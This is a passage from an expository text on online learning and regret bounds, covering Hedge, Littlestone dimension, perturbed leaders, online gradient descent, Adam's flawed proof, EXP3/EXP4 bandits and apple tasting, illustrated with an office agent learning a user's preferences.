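The previous section's limit of 9 applies to all of the agent's mistakes when one rule is perfect. The limit of 186 here applies to how many more mistakes the agent makes than the best rule, and it holds even if all 1,000 rules are bad and the user's exceptions fall on the tasks where they mislead the agent most.

Most of the difference pays for that last possibility. Ben-David and colleagues also study a user who has a settled preference that matches one of the rules, but who reacts the wrong way at random, independently on each task, with a probability of at most γ. They count only the tasks on which the agent misjudges the settled preference. For γ below ½, Hedge with a rate of ½ ln((1 − γ)/γ) keeps the expected number of such mistakes to

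ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))).

For γ = 10%, this limit is about 17. The user gives the wrong reaction on about 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks, but the agent misjudges what the user really wants only about 17 times, however long the sequence is. At γ = 25% the limit is 52. Random exceptions therefore cause few misjudgements, because they count against all rules about equally and cannot keep a bad rule close to the best one for long. This relies on the exceptions being independent. If a user is in a bad mood for a week, the exceptions may all favour the same bad rule, and then only the bound of 186 is guaranteed.

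### No learner can do much better

Suppose that the user's reactions are fair coin tosses and each of the 1,000 rules also predicts by tossing a coin. Any learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average, and so does each rule, with a standard deviation of 50. But regret is measured against the luckiest of the 1,000 rules, which makes about 4,838 mistakes on average, about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The learner's average regret is therefore about 162. Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 186, and no learner can guarantee less than about 162 for every set of 1,000 rules, because some sequence of tasks must lead to a regret at least as high as the average.

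For large N, the luckiest rule is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations better than the mean, and the standard deviation is √T/2. Their product is √(T ln N / 2), which is exactly Hedge's bound. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used this argument to prove that the ratio between the best possible regret and Hedge's bound approaches 1 as N and T grow. They also describe the exactly optimal learner. Before each prediction, it calculates the best rule's expected final result if the user objects and if the user accepts, and sets its probability from the difference. This calculation is far too slow to be practical.

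With few rules, Hedge is further from the optimum. For two rules and 10,000 tasks, its regret bound is 59, while the optimal learner has a regret of about 40. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) show in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that Hedge's bound is tight for any even number of rules, by constructing sequences on which its regret approaches √(T ln N / 2) as the horizon grows. Lowering the learning rate over time doesn't help. For a much wider family of algorithms that update weights in this way, worst-case regret is still at least two thirds as high.

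### Infinite classes

Hedge needs a finite list of rules because its bound contains ln N. Ben-David and colleagues extended it to infinite classes by replacing the rules with a finite set of simulated learners, called *experts*, that together imitate every rule in the class.

Each expert runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm but predicts the opposite of its output in the rounds on the expert's list. In every round, the algorithm is then updated as if the expert's prediction were correct. If the user always reacted as a given rule in the class predicts, the Standard Optimal Algorithm would make at most d mistakes, where d is the Littlestone dimension. The expert whose list contains exactly the rounds with those mistakes makes the same predictions as the rule on all T tasks. Experts with at most d rounds on their lists are therefore enough to match every rule in the class, and Hedge can run on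 them.

The client rules from the previous section still have dimension 1 when there are infinitely many clients. The Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts no objection until the user first objects, so expert 37 predicts "accepts" for the first 36 tasks and "objects" on task 37. If task 37 is the first mail for some client, the expert then predicts an objection to all later mail for that client and to nothing else, as that client's rule does. There is one such expert for each of the 10,000 tasks, plus one that never predicts an objection. With these 10,001 experts, Hedge has a regret of at most 215. The bound was 186 with 1,000 clients, so allowing infinitely many raises it by 29 mistakes.

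In general, when T is at least 2 and d is at least 1, there are at most T^d experts (with a negligible correction when d is 1), so regret is at most of order √(dT ln T). The lower bound again uses coin tosses. The adversary divides the tasks into d blocks. Throughout the first block, it asks the question at the top of a mistake tree of depth d and tosses a coin for each answer. It then follows the branch for the more frequent answer and does the same with the next question. The learner is wrong half the time on average, while some rule in the class gives the more frequent answer in every block. Ben-David and colleagues show that this rule's advantage adds up to at least √(dT/8), or 35 mistakes for d = 1 and 10,000 tasks.

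That left a gap of √(ln T) between the upper and lower bounds, which is about a factor of three at 10,000 tasks. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) closed it in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*. They proved that the best possible regret is of order √(dT), but the theorem gives no constant, so we can't use it to calculate a number for the office agent.

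The proof by Alon and colleagues came from a question about sampling. An adversary produces a stream of items one at a time, learns after each whether a sampler has kept it, and tries to make the sample unrepresentative. They asked when a small sample still gives accurate frequencies for every set in a collection at once. They proved that a sample whose size doesn't depend on the length of the stream is enough exactly when the collection has a finite Littlestone dimension. The quantity that controls the sampling error also controls regret, so a sharp bound on one gives a sharp bound on the other. Doron-Arad and colleagues have since applied the result to models that generate M tokens when the learner sees only the last one. Regret is then at most of order √(Td log M), and for some classes no learner can do better.

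### Following a perturbed leader

Like halving, Hedge is impractical for long lists of rules because it keeps a weight for every rule. For the 3¹⁰⁰ rules about 100 yes-or-no features, its regret bound is still a reasonable 741 mistakes, but no computer could keep that many weights. Computation is even harder for infinite classes, which can need about T^d experts, each running the Standard Optimal Algorithm.

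For many large classes, there is a fast way to find the rule with the fewest mistakes on past tasks, which is roughly what ordinary classifier training does. *Follow the leader* uses the best rule so far in each round, but it is deterministic, so Cover's adversary defeats it. *Follow the perturbed leader* fixes this by adding random noise to each rule's total loss before picking the best. The method goes back to Hannan's 1957 paper, and according to *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010), later work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala turned it into an influential family of algorithms.

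The size of the noise involves the same kind of trade-off as Hedge's learning rate. Noise of order √T makes the agent choose rules that are up to about √T mistakes worse than the leader. But one more task then changes which rule leads after the noise is added with a probability of only about 1/√T, so an adversary who knows the totals can't predict the agent's choice well enough to exploit it. Each effect adds about √T mistakes over the whole sequence, ignoring the dependence on N. If the agent gives each rule independent noise from a Gumbel distribution of the right scale, it picks every rule with exactly the probability that Hedge would.

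Drawing separate noise for every rule would mean going through the long list of rules again. Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, attach the noise to past tasks instead. Before each prediction, their learner draws a fresh random number for every past task from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4√(ln T), or about 12 for the office agent. It subtracts that number from the total loss of every rule that predicts "objects" on the task, then looks for the rule with the lowest total. This takes one call to the optimiser per round and avoids listing the rules. The regret is at most of order √(T ln N) × ln² T, which matches Hedge's up to logarithmic factors. For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces ln N, up to another logarithmic factor.

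The result requires the tasks to be drawn independently from one distribution, which the learner doesn't have to know. Only the user's reactions may be adversarial. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because Hazan and Tomer Koren showed in 2016 that a fast optimiser is not enough in general when the adversary controls everything. Alessandro Lazaric and Rémi Munos asked in 2012 whether an efficient learner could reach the optimal rate in this mixed setting. Until September 2026, the best efficient method for reactions that adapt without restriction had regret of order T^(3/4).

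The key idea is that if all the rules close to the lead after the noise is added agree about a new task, a small change in the totals can't change the prediction. Buzaglo and Hazan show that such rules rarely disagree on past tasks. With 10,000 past tasks and 1,000 rules, the rules within one mistake of the lead disagree on at most about 530 tasks in expectation. It is harder to show that they also rarely disagree on new tasks, because the user's adversarial reactions make the set of leading rules depend on the past tasks. The proof avoids this problem by using only the past tasks on which the leading rules agree and the noise is large enough to outweigh the user's reaction. These tasks can serve as a fair sample for estimating disagreement on new ones.

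This idea came from an AI model. After long discussions with OpenAI's GPT Sol about related problems, Hazan asked GPT Astra about this setting on September 7, 2026. Astra produced a four-page proof of a very similar result that also used disagreement among the leading rules. The proof's counting argument was more complicated than the final version's, lost additional logarithmic factors and did not extend to infinite classes. The researchers developed the final proof with the model, and they rederived and checked every step.

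The new bound is not yet useful for the office agent. Even without its unknown constant, √(T ln N) × ln² T is about 22,000, more than twice the number of tasks. The algorithm may do much better in practice than its bound, but it has to solve a new optimisation problem over all past tasks before every prediction. If the rules were large neural networks, that would mean training a network 10,000 times.

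## Choosing from a continuous set of decisions

Hedge chooses from a finite list, but many decisions are points on a continuous scale. Suppose the office agent also sets the tone of every email it writes, from 0 (very formal) to 1 (very casual). After each email, the user says whether it was too casual or too formal. A tone of x has a loss of x if the email was too casual and 1 − x if it was too formal.

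This is a small case of *online convex optimisation*. In each round t, the learner picks a point xₜ from a convex set, then sees a convex loss function fₜ and incurs the loss fₜ(xₜ). The comparator is the single point with the lowest total loss over all rounds, chosen in hindsight. A point can be one number, as here, or a list of thousands of numbers. Choosing among rules is also a special case, because the probabilities Hedge assigns to its rules form a point in a convex set, and the expected loss is a linear function of that point.

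### Always playing the best past point

In the guessing game, a player who always guesses the average of the past numbers has very low regret. That average is the point with the lowest total loss so far, so the player is following the leader. The same method fails badly when the decision is the tone of emails.

Suppose the first email is only slightly too formal, with a loss of (1 − x)/2, and the comments then alternate between "too casual" and "too formal". After the first comment, the tone with the lowest total loss so far is 1, so the agent writes a very casual email, and the user finds it too casual. The two losses now add up to ½ + x/2, which is lowest at 0, so the agent writes a very formal email, and the user finds it too formal. The agent has a loss of 1 on every email from the second on, so its total loss over 10,000 emails is at least 9,999. Any fixed tone has a total loss of about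 5,000, so the regret is also about 5,000. Orabona gives this example on a scale from −1 to 1, where the regret is at least T − 3/2.

The agent fails because its decisions are unstable. The two ends of the scale are almost tied, and each comment moves the leader from one end to the other. Shalev-Shwartz proves that the regret of following the leader is at most the sum of the differences fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(xₜ₊₁), which is how much the learner would have reduced its loss by making each update one round earlier. In the guessing game, one more number shifts the average by at most 1/t, so these differences are small.

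### Online gradient descent

*Online gradient descent*, from Zinkevich's 2003 paper, limits how far one round can move the decision. The *gradient* of a loss function at a point is the list of its slopes there, one for each number the learner is choosing. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner plays xₜ and sees the loss function.
2. It computes the gradient gₜ at xₜ and moves to xₜ − ηgₜ, where η is the step size.
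3. If this point lies outside the set, the learner goes to the nearest point inside (the *projection*). The result is xₜ₊₁.

With a step size of 0.4 and a starting tone of 0.5, three emails might go like this:

| Email | Tone | Comment | Loss | Gradient | After the step | Next tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | too formal | 0.5 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | too formal | 0.1 | −1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
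| 3 | 1.0 | too casual | 1.0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent's total loss is 1.6. The best fixed tone is 1, with a total loss of 1, so the regret is 0.6.

### The proof

The proof tracks the distance between the learner's point and the comparator u, which can be any fixed point in the set. Let D be the diameter of the set (the largest distance between two of its points) and G the largest possible gradient length.

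Projection never moves a point further from any point inside the set. Therefore

‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − ηgₜ − u‖² = ‖xₜ − u‖² − 2η gₜ · (xₜ − u) + η²‖gₜ‖².

A convex function never falls below its tangents. Applied to the tangent at xₜ, this gives

fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ gₜ · (xₜ − u).

Putting the two together and dividing by 2η gives a bound on the regret of a single round:

fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ (‖xₜ − u‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.

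When we add this up over all rounds, every squared distance except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The first is at most D² and the last only helps, so

Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The two terms are equal at η = D/(G√T), which gives the lowest bound, DG√T.

Whenever the learner does much worse than u, its next step brings it closer to u, and it can't keep getting closer forever. The second term accounts for overshooting. Orabona points out that the term arises because the learner commits to xₜ before it sees the loss.

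For the tone of emails, D and G are both 1. With 10,000 emails the best step size is 0.01, and the regret is at most 50 + 50 = 100, or 0.01 per email. On the alternating comments where follow-the-leader did badly, an agent that starts at 0.5 stays between 0.495 and 0.505, and its regret is about 50, compared with 5,000 for follow-the-leader.

Starting in the middle also lowers the regret bound to 50 with a step size of 0.005, because no tone is then more than ½ away. Hedge's bound is 59 for the same problem, treated as a choice between "always formal" and "always casual". An agent that doesn't know how many emails will come can use the step size D/(G√(2t)) in round t. Its regret after 10,000 emails is then at most 141, wherever it starts.

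The bound doesn't depend explicitly on how many numbers the learner is choosing, although D and G often grow with it. The losses don't need to be smooth. Where a convex function has a kink, the learner can replace the gradient with the slope of any line that touches the function there and never rises above it.

### Regularised leaders and mirror descent

Another way to stabilise the leader is to add a fixed penalty, called the *regulariser*. *Follow the regularised leader* picks the point that minimises the total past loss plus the penalty R(x)/η. For convex losses, the learner can replace each past loss with its tangent, since regret on the tangents is at least as high as regret on the losses. It then only has to store the sum of the gradients.

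The regulariser R determines the algorithm. If R is half the squared distance from the starting point, each new gradient g shifts the minimiser by −ηg, which is gradient descent. If the points are probabilities wᵢ over a list of rules and R is the sum of wᵢ ln wᵢ (negative entropy), the minimiser gives each rule a probability proportional to e^(−η × total loss), which is Hedge.

*Mirror descent* works from the current point and doesn't go back over the whole past. The next point minimises

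η gₜ · x + B(x, xₜ),

where B(x, xₜ) is the *Bregman divergence*, the gap at x between R and its tangent at xₜ. It measures how far x is from the current point in a geometry that R defines. The same two regularisers again give gradient descent and Hedge. Orabona's book presents most of online learning as variants of these two methods.

The two methods can differ at the edge of the set. In the three-email example, gradient descent stops at 1 after the second email and discards the rest of the step, which would have taken it to 1.3. The regularised leader also plays 1, but it keeps the full sum of gradients, so after the third email it plays 0.9 while gradient descent plays 0.6.

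The choice of regulariser can greatly change the regret bound. If the agent used gradient descent to choose probabilities for its 1,000 candidate rules, the set of possible choices would have a diameter of √2, but the gradient, which lists the losses of all 1,000 rules, could have a length of √1,000, or about 32. The bound for 10,000 tasks would then be 4,472, compared with 186 for Hedge, which uses entropy as its regulariser. With entropy, the bound depends on the largest single loss, which is at most 1, and on the distance from the starting point to any rule, which is ln 1,000 = 6.9.

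### Why √T, and when logarithmic regret is possible

The coin-toss argument that limits learners with a list of rules also applies to the tone of emails. If the user tosses a coin for each email to decide between "too casual" and "too formal", the better end of the scale in hindsight has a total loss about 40 lower than any agent's on average, so no agent can guarantee a regret below about 40. Orabona proves that the bound DG√T is optimal in general, up to a constant factor.

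This argument relies on the losses being linear, and regret is much smaller when they are curved. Suppose the user has a preferred tone y for each email and the loss is (x − y)². If y is 0 or 1 at random, an agent that always plays ½ has a total loss of 2,500. The best tone in hindsight is the average of the y's, which typically differs from ½ by only about 0.005. Playing it for all 10,000 emails would reduce the total loss by just ¼ on average.

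The relevant condition is *strong convexity*. A function is σ-strongly convex if at any distance r from the point of contact, it lies at least σr²/2 above its tangent. In the proof, this subtracts σ‖xₜ − u‖²/2 from the regret of each round. With a step size of 1/(σt) in round t, the subtracted terms cancel all the distances, and only the overshooting terms remain:

Regret ≤ (G²/2σ)(1 + ln T).

The squared loss on this scale has σ = 2 and G = 2, so the bound is 1 + ln T, or 10.2 after 10,000 emails. The general bound DG√T is 200. With these step sizes, gradient descent plays exactly the average of the past y's, as follow-the-leader does in the guessing game, so the bound for that algorithm falls from 41 to 10.2.

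Strong convexity often fails when there are many numbers to choose. Suppose the agent predicts the preferred tone as a weighted sum of 100 features of the email. The squared loss is curved in only one direction, because changing the weights without changing this prediction leaves the loss unchanged. The loss still satisfies a weaker condition called *exp-concavity*, which requires e^(−αf) to be concave for some positive α. If predictions are never off by more than 1, α = ½ works.

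For such losses, Elad Hazan, Amit Agarwal and Satyen Kale introduced the *online Newton step* in 2007. It keeps a matrix that records the directions of all past gradients and takes shorter steps in directions where the gradients have been large. Its regret is at most of order d(1/α + GD) ln T, where d is the number of weights.

The factor d matters at realistic horizons. For 100 features and 10,000 emails, d ln T is 921, while √T is 100. Ignoring constants, the logarithmic bound falls below gradient descent's only after about two million emails. Each update also takes on the order of d² operations, plus a projection that can be slow to compute.

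### Learning what a user wants from the user's choices

Regret can even stay below a fixed limit forever if the feedback is consistent. In *online inverse optimisation*, each task offers several options, and each option has *d* attributes, such as cost, speed and risk. The agent recommends an option and then sees which one the user picks. The user always picks the best option according to a fixed set of weights on the attributes. The agent never sees these weights or learns how bad its recommendation was. Its regret is the total amount by which its recommendations fall short of the user's choices, measured by the user's weights.

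*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm whose regret stays below 13√d for d attributes, however many tasks there are. The user's weights and each option's attributes are vectors of length at most 1, so a single recommendation can fall short by at most 2. With 100 attributes, the algorithm's total regret is at most about 128, while the largest possible regret over 10,000 tasks is 20,000.

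The order √d is optimal. In round i, an adversary can offer two options that differ only in attribute i, with values 1 and −1. The user's weight on that attribute is 1/√d or −1/√d at random. The agent has to guess, so its expected shortfall is 1/√d per round. After d rounds this adds up to √d, or 10 for 100 attributes.

For this problem, gradient descent had given a regret bound of order √T, and a 2025 paper used the online Newton step to reach d ln T. In September 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues proved a bound of order d that does not depend on T and is about 2,080 for 100 attributes. The same month, Shinsaku Sakaue reached √d, but the bound has a constant factor of about two million and the algorithm has no polynomial limit on its running time.

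The new algorithm keeps an estimate of the user's weights. After a wrong recommendation, it moves the estimate in the direction of the difference between the user's choice and its recommendation. Like the online Newton step, it then shortens future steps in that direction. The September algorithm of order d shortens them permanently, so it can only do so slightly, or the estimate could get stuck far from the true weights. The new algorithm can shorten its steps much more because it undoes the shortening once the estimate has moved far enough in that direction.

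Colosseum, a fully automated system of AI agents built on Google's Gemini 4, produced the entire proof. The researchers checked and edited it, and published a version verified in the proof assistant Lean. Colosseum's output also covers inconsistent feedback, which adds a term proportional to the total size of the inconsistencies. This matters because real users don't apply fixed weights to everything.

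### What convexity contributes

The proof for gradient descent uses the convexity of the losses only once, in the inequality fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ gₜ · (xₜ − u). With this inequality, the gradient gₜ at the learner's point xₜ limits how much lower the loss can be at any other point u in the set. Without convexity, the loss could rise gently from xₜ before falling into a deep valley, and a gradient step would move the learner away from the valley.

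According to Barakat, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence*, no deterministic algorithm has sublinear regret on non-convex losses in general. But a randomised learner can still do well when each decision consists of only a few numbers. Suppose the loss from a tone of x can have any shape, as long as it never changes by more than x does. The agent can run Hedge on 100 evenly spaced tones. One of them is within 0.005 of the best tone, which adds at most 50 to the regret over 10,000 emails, and Hedge's regret against the 100 tones is at most 152. The total regret is therefore at most 202, only about twice the bound for gradient descent.

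A grid search requires too much computation when there are many variables. With 100 values for each variable, a grid over ten variables has 10²⁰ points. A neural network may have billions of weights, so gradient methods are the only practical option, but their regret bounds assume convexity.

### AdaGrad, Adam and neural networks

Training a neural network closely resembles online gradient descent. Each batch of training examples is a round, the network's weights are the decision, and the loss is the network's error on the batch. If this loss were convex in the weights and the batches were random, the weights averaged over the whole run would have an expected excess loss of at most the regret divided by the number of rounds, T.

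Regret analysis also led to better training methods. If each weight has its own allowed range, the regret bound splits into a separate sum for each weight, so each weight can have its own step size. *AdaGrad*, which John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer published in 2011, divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its squared gradients so far. A weight whose range has width D then adds at most D√2 times that square root to the regret.

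This helps with rare features. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 emails are in French, and the weight for French has a gradient of length 1 on those and 0 on the others. With D = 1, this weight adds at most 14 to AdaGrad's regret bound. With a common step size of 0.01, it would add about 50, because the weight moves too slowly on the French emails.

AdaGrad's step sizes can only shrink, which is a drawback in long training runs. *Adam*, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, replaces the sum of squared gradients with a moving average that gives older gradients less weight. It also uses a moving average of the gradients themselves. Adam became a standard method for training neural networks. The original paper included a proof that its regret on convex losses is of order √T.

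That proof was wrong. In 2018, Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed that it assumed a weight's step size never grows. When step sizes change, the distances in the proof cancel properly only under this assumption, but Adam's step size can grow again as the effect of a large past gradient fades.

They also gave a simple counterexample in which the decision x lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is 3x in every third round and −x in the other two. Over three rounds the losses add up to x, so the best decision is −1. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so with a short enough memory, the gradient of 3 moves the decision down by only about one step, while the two gradients of −1 together move it up by about 1.7. An agent that starts at 1 therefore keeps returning to 1, the worst possible decision. Its regret grows by at least 2 every three rounds, and exceeds 6,600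 after 10,000 rounds.

The memory in this example is much shorter than in practice, but Reddi and colleagues constructed similar failures for longer memories, including the usual settings. Their correction uses the largest moving average so far, so that steps never grow. Orabona cites this as a reason to insist on proofs, because tests on fixed datasets, which are not adversarial, may never reveal the failure.

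Even a correct proof of Adam's regret bound would not have covered neural networks, because their losses are not convex in the weights. Adam's success in practice is therefore no evidence for a regret bound. There is also little reason to avoid using Adam for training just because it fails on an artificial sequence. Experiments would be needed to find out whether trained networks behave as if they had low regret.

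### Losses that are convex in disguise

Some non-convex losses become convex after a change of variables. Suppose the agent sets the tone indirectly, through internal settings x that produce a tone q(x). The loss may be a convex function of the tone but not of the settings. Barakat and colleagues call such losses *hidden-convex*. The agent doesn't know q, so it can't use the change of variables directly to make the problem convex.

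The learner can still use ordinary gradient descent on the settings. If a suitable regulariser exists, the corresponding steps in the results are close to those of mirror descent with that regulariser. Udaya Ghai, Zhou Lu and Elad Hazan used this connection to prove a regret bound of order T^(2/3). In May 2026, Barakat and colleagues showed that the two algorithms stay closer together than the earlier proof had established, which lowers the bound to order √T. At 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464 and √T is 100, but the constants that multiply them are large. If q and its inverse distort distances by up to a factor of 2, with similar limits on their curvature, and the other constants are 1, the bound is about 3,600.

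The way q stretches distances must match the curvature of some convex function, which then serves as the regulariser. This always holds when q acts on a single number or changes each number separately, but it can fail when q mixes several numbers.

Gradient descent can then have linear regret. Barakat and colleagues construct a smooth q for two numbers and an adversary that chooses the losses so that the learner's results go round a small square and return to the start. The convex proof bounds regret using the change in the learner's distance to the comparator, which is zero over a full lap. That argument doesn't hold here, and every lap adds the same positive amount of regret. The adversary can repeat the lap indefinitely. A smaller step size doesn't help, because each lap then takes more rounds and adds proportionally more regret. The researchers worked out this example and its proof with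 ChatGPT. Whether some other algorithm can avoid linear regret in such cases is still open.

These results don't extend to neural networks in general, because the map q has to be reversible. Swapping two neurons in a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's behaviour.

### Losses with jumps

A tiny change in a decision can also make the loss jump. Suppose the agent asks for approval before any payment above a limit x. If x rises past the amount of a payment, the agent stops asking about that payment. Such a loss is *piecewise Lipschitz*, meaning it changes at a limited rate except at certain jumps. Similar losses arise when a program tunes the settings of another algorithm. *Semi-bandit Optimization in the Dispersed Setting (2019)* lists clustering methods, solvers for integer programs and auction design among the examples.

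Gradients are useless here because the loss can be flat between jumps. Cohen-Addad and Kanade (2016), in *Online Optimization of Smoothed Piecewise Constant Functions*, note that any learner has linear regret if the adversary can place the jumps exactly where it wants, even if the loss is constant between them. The adversary can keep halving the gap that contains the best decision, as it does with thresholds. They obtain sublinear regret when the locations of the jumps are partly random.

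For example, suppose every round's loss has one jump, at a random place between 0 and 1, and is constant on either side. The agent can divide the scale into 100 intervals and run Hedge on their midpoints. About 100 of the 10,000 jumps fall into each interval, and very probably no interval gets more than about 130. The best decision and the midpoint of its interval can have different losses only in the rounds whose jumps fall in that interval, so using midpoints adds at most about 130 to Hedge's regret of 152, for a total of less than 300. The bound holds because the jumps aren't concentrated in any short interval, a property called *dispersion*.

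In practice, jumps often occur at the solutions of an equation, such as a polynomial equation whose coefficients vary from round to round. The solutions may be concentrated even if every coefficient is widely spread. For example, x² + ax + b has a root at ½ in every round if b always equals −¼ − a/2. *Online Optimization of Piecewise-Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data-Driven Algorithm Design* (Balcan, Pegden and Sharma, Conference on Learning Theory, 2026) poses open questions about when sublinear regret is possible for such losses. One is which conditions on the coefficients keep the probability of a root in a short interval proportional to the interval's length.

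In August, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Root Anti-Concentration via Projective Incidence and Ordered Root Laws*, answered this for decisions that consist of a single number. The probability is proportional to the length exactly when the smallest root, the second smallest and so on each have a bounded probability density. They also answered a second question, about sums of other fixed functions with random coefficients, where the limit depends on how fast the relative sizes of the functions change with x. (These conditions are sufficient for low regret but not necessary. A jump that is always at ½ violates them, yet an agent can simply learn which side is better.)

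Wang and colleagues applied their results to two methods that classify data points by linking similar ones in a graph. For tuning a setting of each method, they obtained regret bounds that grow as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and with the square of the number of points in the graph. With 100 points and 10,000 rounds, each bound is a million before constants, so the bounds are informative only over much longer horizons.

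## Learning when only the chosen action's outcome is seen

So far, the user has commented on every action the office agent considered, including those it dropped. Agents rarely get this much feedback. Suppose the agent can handle each task in one of 10 ways, such as emailing the client, phoning, asking a colleague or waiting. If it emails and the client complains, the agent learns the loss of emailing, but nobody finds out how a phone call would have gone. *Introduction to Online Optimization* (Bubeck, 2011) gives the example of a shop that sets a price for each customer. The customer is unlikely to reveal the most they would pay, so the shop only learns how well the price it set did.

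Feedback that shows the agent only the outcome of its chosen action is called bandit feedback. The name comes from a gambler who must find the best of K slot machines ("one-armed bandits") by playing them. The agent must sometimes try actions that look worse (exploration), because it can't learn about them any other way, but each try may bring a larger loss than the action that looks best (exploitation).

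### EXP3

Hedge needs the loss of every option in every round. *EXP3*, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced, runs Hedge on estimated losses instead. The name stands for exploration, exploitation and exponentiation. Every action starts with a weight of 1, and each round has three steps:

1. The agent picks an action at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
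2. It sees the loss of that action and divides it by the probability with which it picked the action. This is the action's estimated loss. The estimate for every other action is 0.
3. It multiplies each weight by e^(−η × estimated loss).

The division in step 2 is called *importance weighting*, and it makes up for the rounds in which the agent didn't try the action. If an action has loss ℓ and the agent picks it with probability p, the estimate is ℓ/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its average is p × ℓ/p = ℓ, so the estimate is unbiased for all 10 actions, although the agent sees only one loss each round. As with Hedge, the adversary must fix the losses before the agent draws its action.

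The drawback is that the estimate has high variance for actions the agent rarely picks. At the start, each of the 10 actions has a probability of 0.1, so a loss of 1 becomes an estimate of 10. If an action's probability later falls to 0.01, the same loss becomes an estimate of 100. For an action with probability p and loss ℓ, the average square of the estimate is p × (ℓ/p)² = ℓ²/p, which grows as p shrinks.

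To see what this costs, we can repeat the proof for Hedge with the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which holds for every x ≥ 0. The regret then depends on the squared estimates, each multiplied by the probability of its action. On average that product is p × ℓ²/p = ℓ², and the sum over all actions can be as large as K. With full information, the same sum is an average of squared losses, which never exceeds 1. The result is

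Regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2, which is lowest at √(2TK ln K).

For 10 actions and 10,000 tasks, EXP3's regret bound is 679, compared with 107 for Hedge with full information. The variance of the loss estimates accounts for a factor of √K, about 3.2. The remaining factor of 2 arises because the sharper inequality used for Hedge requires losses of at most 1, and the estimates can exceed 1. Hazan points out that large estimates are also rare, which is why EXP3 can explore and exploit at the same time.

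A factor of √K in the regret is unavoidable. If the user accepts nine of the actions half the time and the tenth slightly more often, the agent can try each action about 1,000 times. Chance alone typically moves the average of 1,000 coin tosses by 0.016, so the agent can't reliably detect an advantage of 0.016. Missing that advantage on every task adds 158 mistakes, which is ½√(KT). *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) cites a rigorous lower bound of √(KT)/20 for losses between 0 and 1, which is 16 here. A different algorithm removes the logarithm from the upper bound, so the best possible regret is of order √(KT), although the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart.

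If each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret can be logarithmic in the number of tasks. The *upper confidence bound* method picks the action with the best optimistic estimate, which is its average result so far plus an allowance for having few observations. If the action is worse than it looks, trying it lowers the estimate. When the best action leads by 10 percentage points, the regret bound Kosoy gives is about 3,700 at 10,000 tasks, and it falls below EXP3's bound only after more than 600,000 tasks.

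### Rules that recommend actions

Each of the agent's 1,000 rules can also recommend one of the 10 actions for each task. Running EXP3 with each rule as a separate option would give a regret bound of 11,754, which is more than the number of tasks. This wastes feedback, because the outcome of an email is evidence about every rule that recommended emailing.

*EXP4*, from the same paper by Auer and colleagues (the fourth "exp" is for experts), uses this evidence:

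1. The agent picks a rule with a probability proportional to its weight and takes the action it recommends. The probability of an action is therefore the total share of weight on the rules that recommend it.
2. It divides the observed loss by this probability.
3. It treats the result as the estimated loss of every rule that recommended the action, and reduces their weights as in EXP3. All other rules keep their weights.

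In the version in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), each rule can also give a probability for every action. The proof in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) bounds the expected regret by (ln N)/η + ηKT/2 for N rules and a constant learning rate. With the best rate, this is

√(2TK ln N).

For the office agent, EXP4's regret bound is about 1,175, or 11.8% of tasks. With full information, Hedge's bound is 186, or 1.9%, however many actions there are. EXP4 would need 40 times as many tasks, 400,000, to guarantee the same average regret as Hedge. Even a million rules would raise EXP4's bound only to 1,662. But the agent has to update every rule's weight, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that this makes EXP4 very slow for long lists of rules.

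### Apple tasting

The agent's original problem is to predict whether the user would object to a planned action, and the agent gets feedback only when it goes ahead. David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long called this problem *apple tasting*, since one way to find out whether an apple is good is to taste it.

Halving can fail completely here, even if one of the 1,000 rules is perfect. Suppose 501 rules wrongly predict that the user objects to calendar changes. The agent follows the majority and declines every calendar change, so it never sees the user's reaction and never deletes a rule. If all 10,000 tasks are calendar changes, it is wrong 10,000 times. With full feedback, it would be wrong at most 9 times. The user never objects, so the agent's record would look perfect to anyone who counted only objections.

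One remedy is for the agent to decline only when all surviving rules predict an objection. It then never declines an acceptable action, so its only mistakes are actions the user objects to. Each mistake eliminates at least one rule, but there may be as many as 999 of them.

Another remedy is to follow the majority but also take a random 3% of the actions it advises against. On average, the agent wrongly declines at most about 33 actions before it tries one that the user accepts, which eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. This can happen at most 9 times, for a total of about 300 wrongly declined actions. The random tries provoke at most another 300 objections, so the limit is about 600 expected mistakes. With the best rate of random tries, the limit grows with √T, whereas with full feedback it doesn't depend on T.

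Half of these 600 mistakes are objections the agent risks on purpose, which is reasonable only if no single action can do lasting harm. The user could instead review a random sample of the declined actions, which would provide the same information more safely.

### Estimating a slope from one or two losses

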